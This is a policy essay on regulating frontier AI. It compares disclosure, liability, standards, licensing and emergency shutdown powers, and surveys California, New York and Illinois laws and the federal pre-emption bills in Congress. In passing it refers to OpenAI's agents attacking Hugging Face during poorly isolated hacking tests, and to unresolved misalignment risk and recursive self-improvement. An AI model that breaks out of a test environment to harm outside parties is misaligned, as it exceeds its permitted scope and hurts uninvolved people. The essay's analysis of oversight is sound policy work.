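Critics who consider disclosure too weak argue that no one can learn safely from a catastrophe. Companies under competitive pressure set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. An outsider who sees that a threshold is too high can complain but cannot change it. When the Future of Life Institute published its December 2025 index, its president, Max Tegmark, said that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute had already called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

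OpenAI reached part of the same conclusion. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that on 9 September the company asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, covering testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The rules Reuters lists do not include a government power to block a model, so OpenAI's proposal is considerably weaker than what the Future of Life Institute wants. OpenAI would benefit if national rules raised its rivals' costs, but its proposal could still be a good one.

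California now wants to go further. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts. Under these, companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as well as verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state would set baseline safety standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

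These are recommendations, not law, but they mark a large change. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. CSIS compared newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan through June 2026, found this requirement in none of them, and concluded that the idea had lost support. Five months later, Newsom's administration was recommending a stronger version.

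The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that disclosure alone is too weak, but less clear evidence for a shutdown power. Even if OpenAI had reported the June warning signs, California could not have made it stop the tests. With a shutdown power, officials would have had about two weeks to act, but they would have needed to understand the warning better than OpenAI's staff did. A binding rule on how to isolate hacking tests might have helped more, because it would have applied before anything went wrong, without anyone having to recognise an emergency.

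### What each instrument requires officials to know

Whether governments should move beyond disclosure depends partly on how much they would need to know to use the alternatives well.

| Instrument | What officials or courts must know | When they must know it | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which facts to ask for, and whether the answers are true | Before or after release | Somebody else has to act |
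| Liability | What caused the harm and, in most cases, whether the developer took reasonable care | After the harm | Damage may exceed what the company can pay |
| Mandatory standards | Which precautions work, and how much is enough | Before the harm | A poor or outdated rule may stay in force |
| Licensing | Whether a particular model is safe enough | Before each use that needs a licence | Tests cannot yet settle the question |
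| Emergency shutdown | Whether a danger is serious enough to justify stopping a model | Within hours or days | Officials may learn too late, or stop a harmless model |

Liability requires the least advance knowledge from government. As the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, this can be an advantage because companies often know more than officials about their risks and the cheapest ways to reduce them. Making companies pay for harm lets them choose the precautions. But liability works badly if victims cannot identify who harmed them, or if the harm exceeds the company's wealth.

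Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion, so it is worth buying. But a company that could pay at most $200 billion in damages would save only $200 million in expected costs, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

Disclosure can make liability work better by helping victims discover who harmed them. Hugging Face, for example, did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible until OpenAI told it. But the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from volunteering such facts, so a liability law probably needs a reporting duty alongside it.

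Licensing requires regulators to know much more than disclosure does. Medicines regulators can refuse a drug because they have established methods for testing whether drugs are safe and effective. METR had access to private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment, and still could not confidently rule out the danger. Supporters of licensing can reply that ignorance is a reason to make the developer prove its case. Under a licensing law, doubt about a model's safety would delay it, whereas under SB 53 the developer can go ahead. Delay is a serious advantage if the possible harm is irreversible. But regulators might also hold back many useful and harmless models, and a licence required only at release would not cover internal use.

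Officials don't need a theory of machine intelligence to mandate encrypted weights, properly isolated test environments, or a pause after a severe alert, because these are fairly ordinary security practices that an inspector could check. But they would struggle to set a limit on the risk of losing control of a model, because nobody can yet measure that risk reliably.

For now, the best approach is probably for governments to make well-understood precautions compulsory and rely on disclosure for questions that researchers are still trying to answer. Disclosure would also be useful alongside other policy instruments, because officials who set standards, grant licences or order shutdowns need facts that only the developer has.

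### The case against state rules

Another objection is that states should not make these rules at all. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so one state's requirements can affect the whole country. Opponents also argue that the federal government is better placed to judge threats to national security. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump objected that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders. The White House also presents regulation as an obstacle in the competition with China.

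The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, made a similar case against SB 813 and AB 1405, the two California auditing laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It said the laws would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). From 2029, for example, only people on California's register may carry out the audits the laws cover. An auditor who meets Illinois's requirements may therefore have to meet another set to do similar work in California.

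The objection is weaker against the disclosure laws. California, New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from one another, and CSIS finds that nine American and international frameworks share the same core: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The three state laws do differ, for example in their deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest.

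Start-ups are also a poor example, because none of the three laws applies until a company trains an extremely large model. The burden would be heaviest for companies just above the revenue threshold. If complying in three states cost a hypothetical $24 million a year, it would take 4.8% of a $500 million company's revenue and about 0.05% of a $50 billion company's. Any fixed cost would produce the same hundredfold difference.

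Whether the laws are worth their cost depends mostly on how large a disaster one considers possible. Suppose that ten developers together spend $200 million a year on compliance. If the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 billion, the laws are worthwhile only if they cut its yearly probability by at least 20 percentage points, which is hard to believe. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.02 percentage points would be enough. No one has measured the laws' effect on this risk, so people could disagree in good faith for years. The laws are less valuable than they could be, however, because they keep so much information from people who could act on it.

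### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

Congress has not pre-empted the state frontier AI laws, meaning it has not passed a federal law that overrides them. The December 2025 order set up the task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, as CSIS reports. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override burdensome state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and by June states were increasing their regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

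The main House proposal began that month as a draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Congress should not pass the draft in that form, but a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

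Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. It would set national rules on transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that increase with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *What They’re Saying*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill but also includes some reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing, wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, companies could stop reporting to the states months before the new federal office could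 receive reports.

Two other proposals differ most over pre-emption of state law. In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In November, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

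| Proposal | Stage reached | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Supporters say it includes emergency response authority | Overrides some, but fewer than the June draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published by mid-September 2026 | Government could block the release of certain models; companies could appeal to a federal court | Overrides them |
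| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November 2026; text still to come | Emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Lets states adopt stronger rules |

All three would go beyond disclosure, which suggests that members of both parties no longer consider it sufficient. OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December 2026 and said that it would support state legislation until then. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January, so developers should prepare to comply with both.
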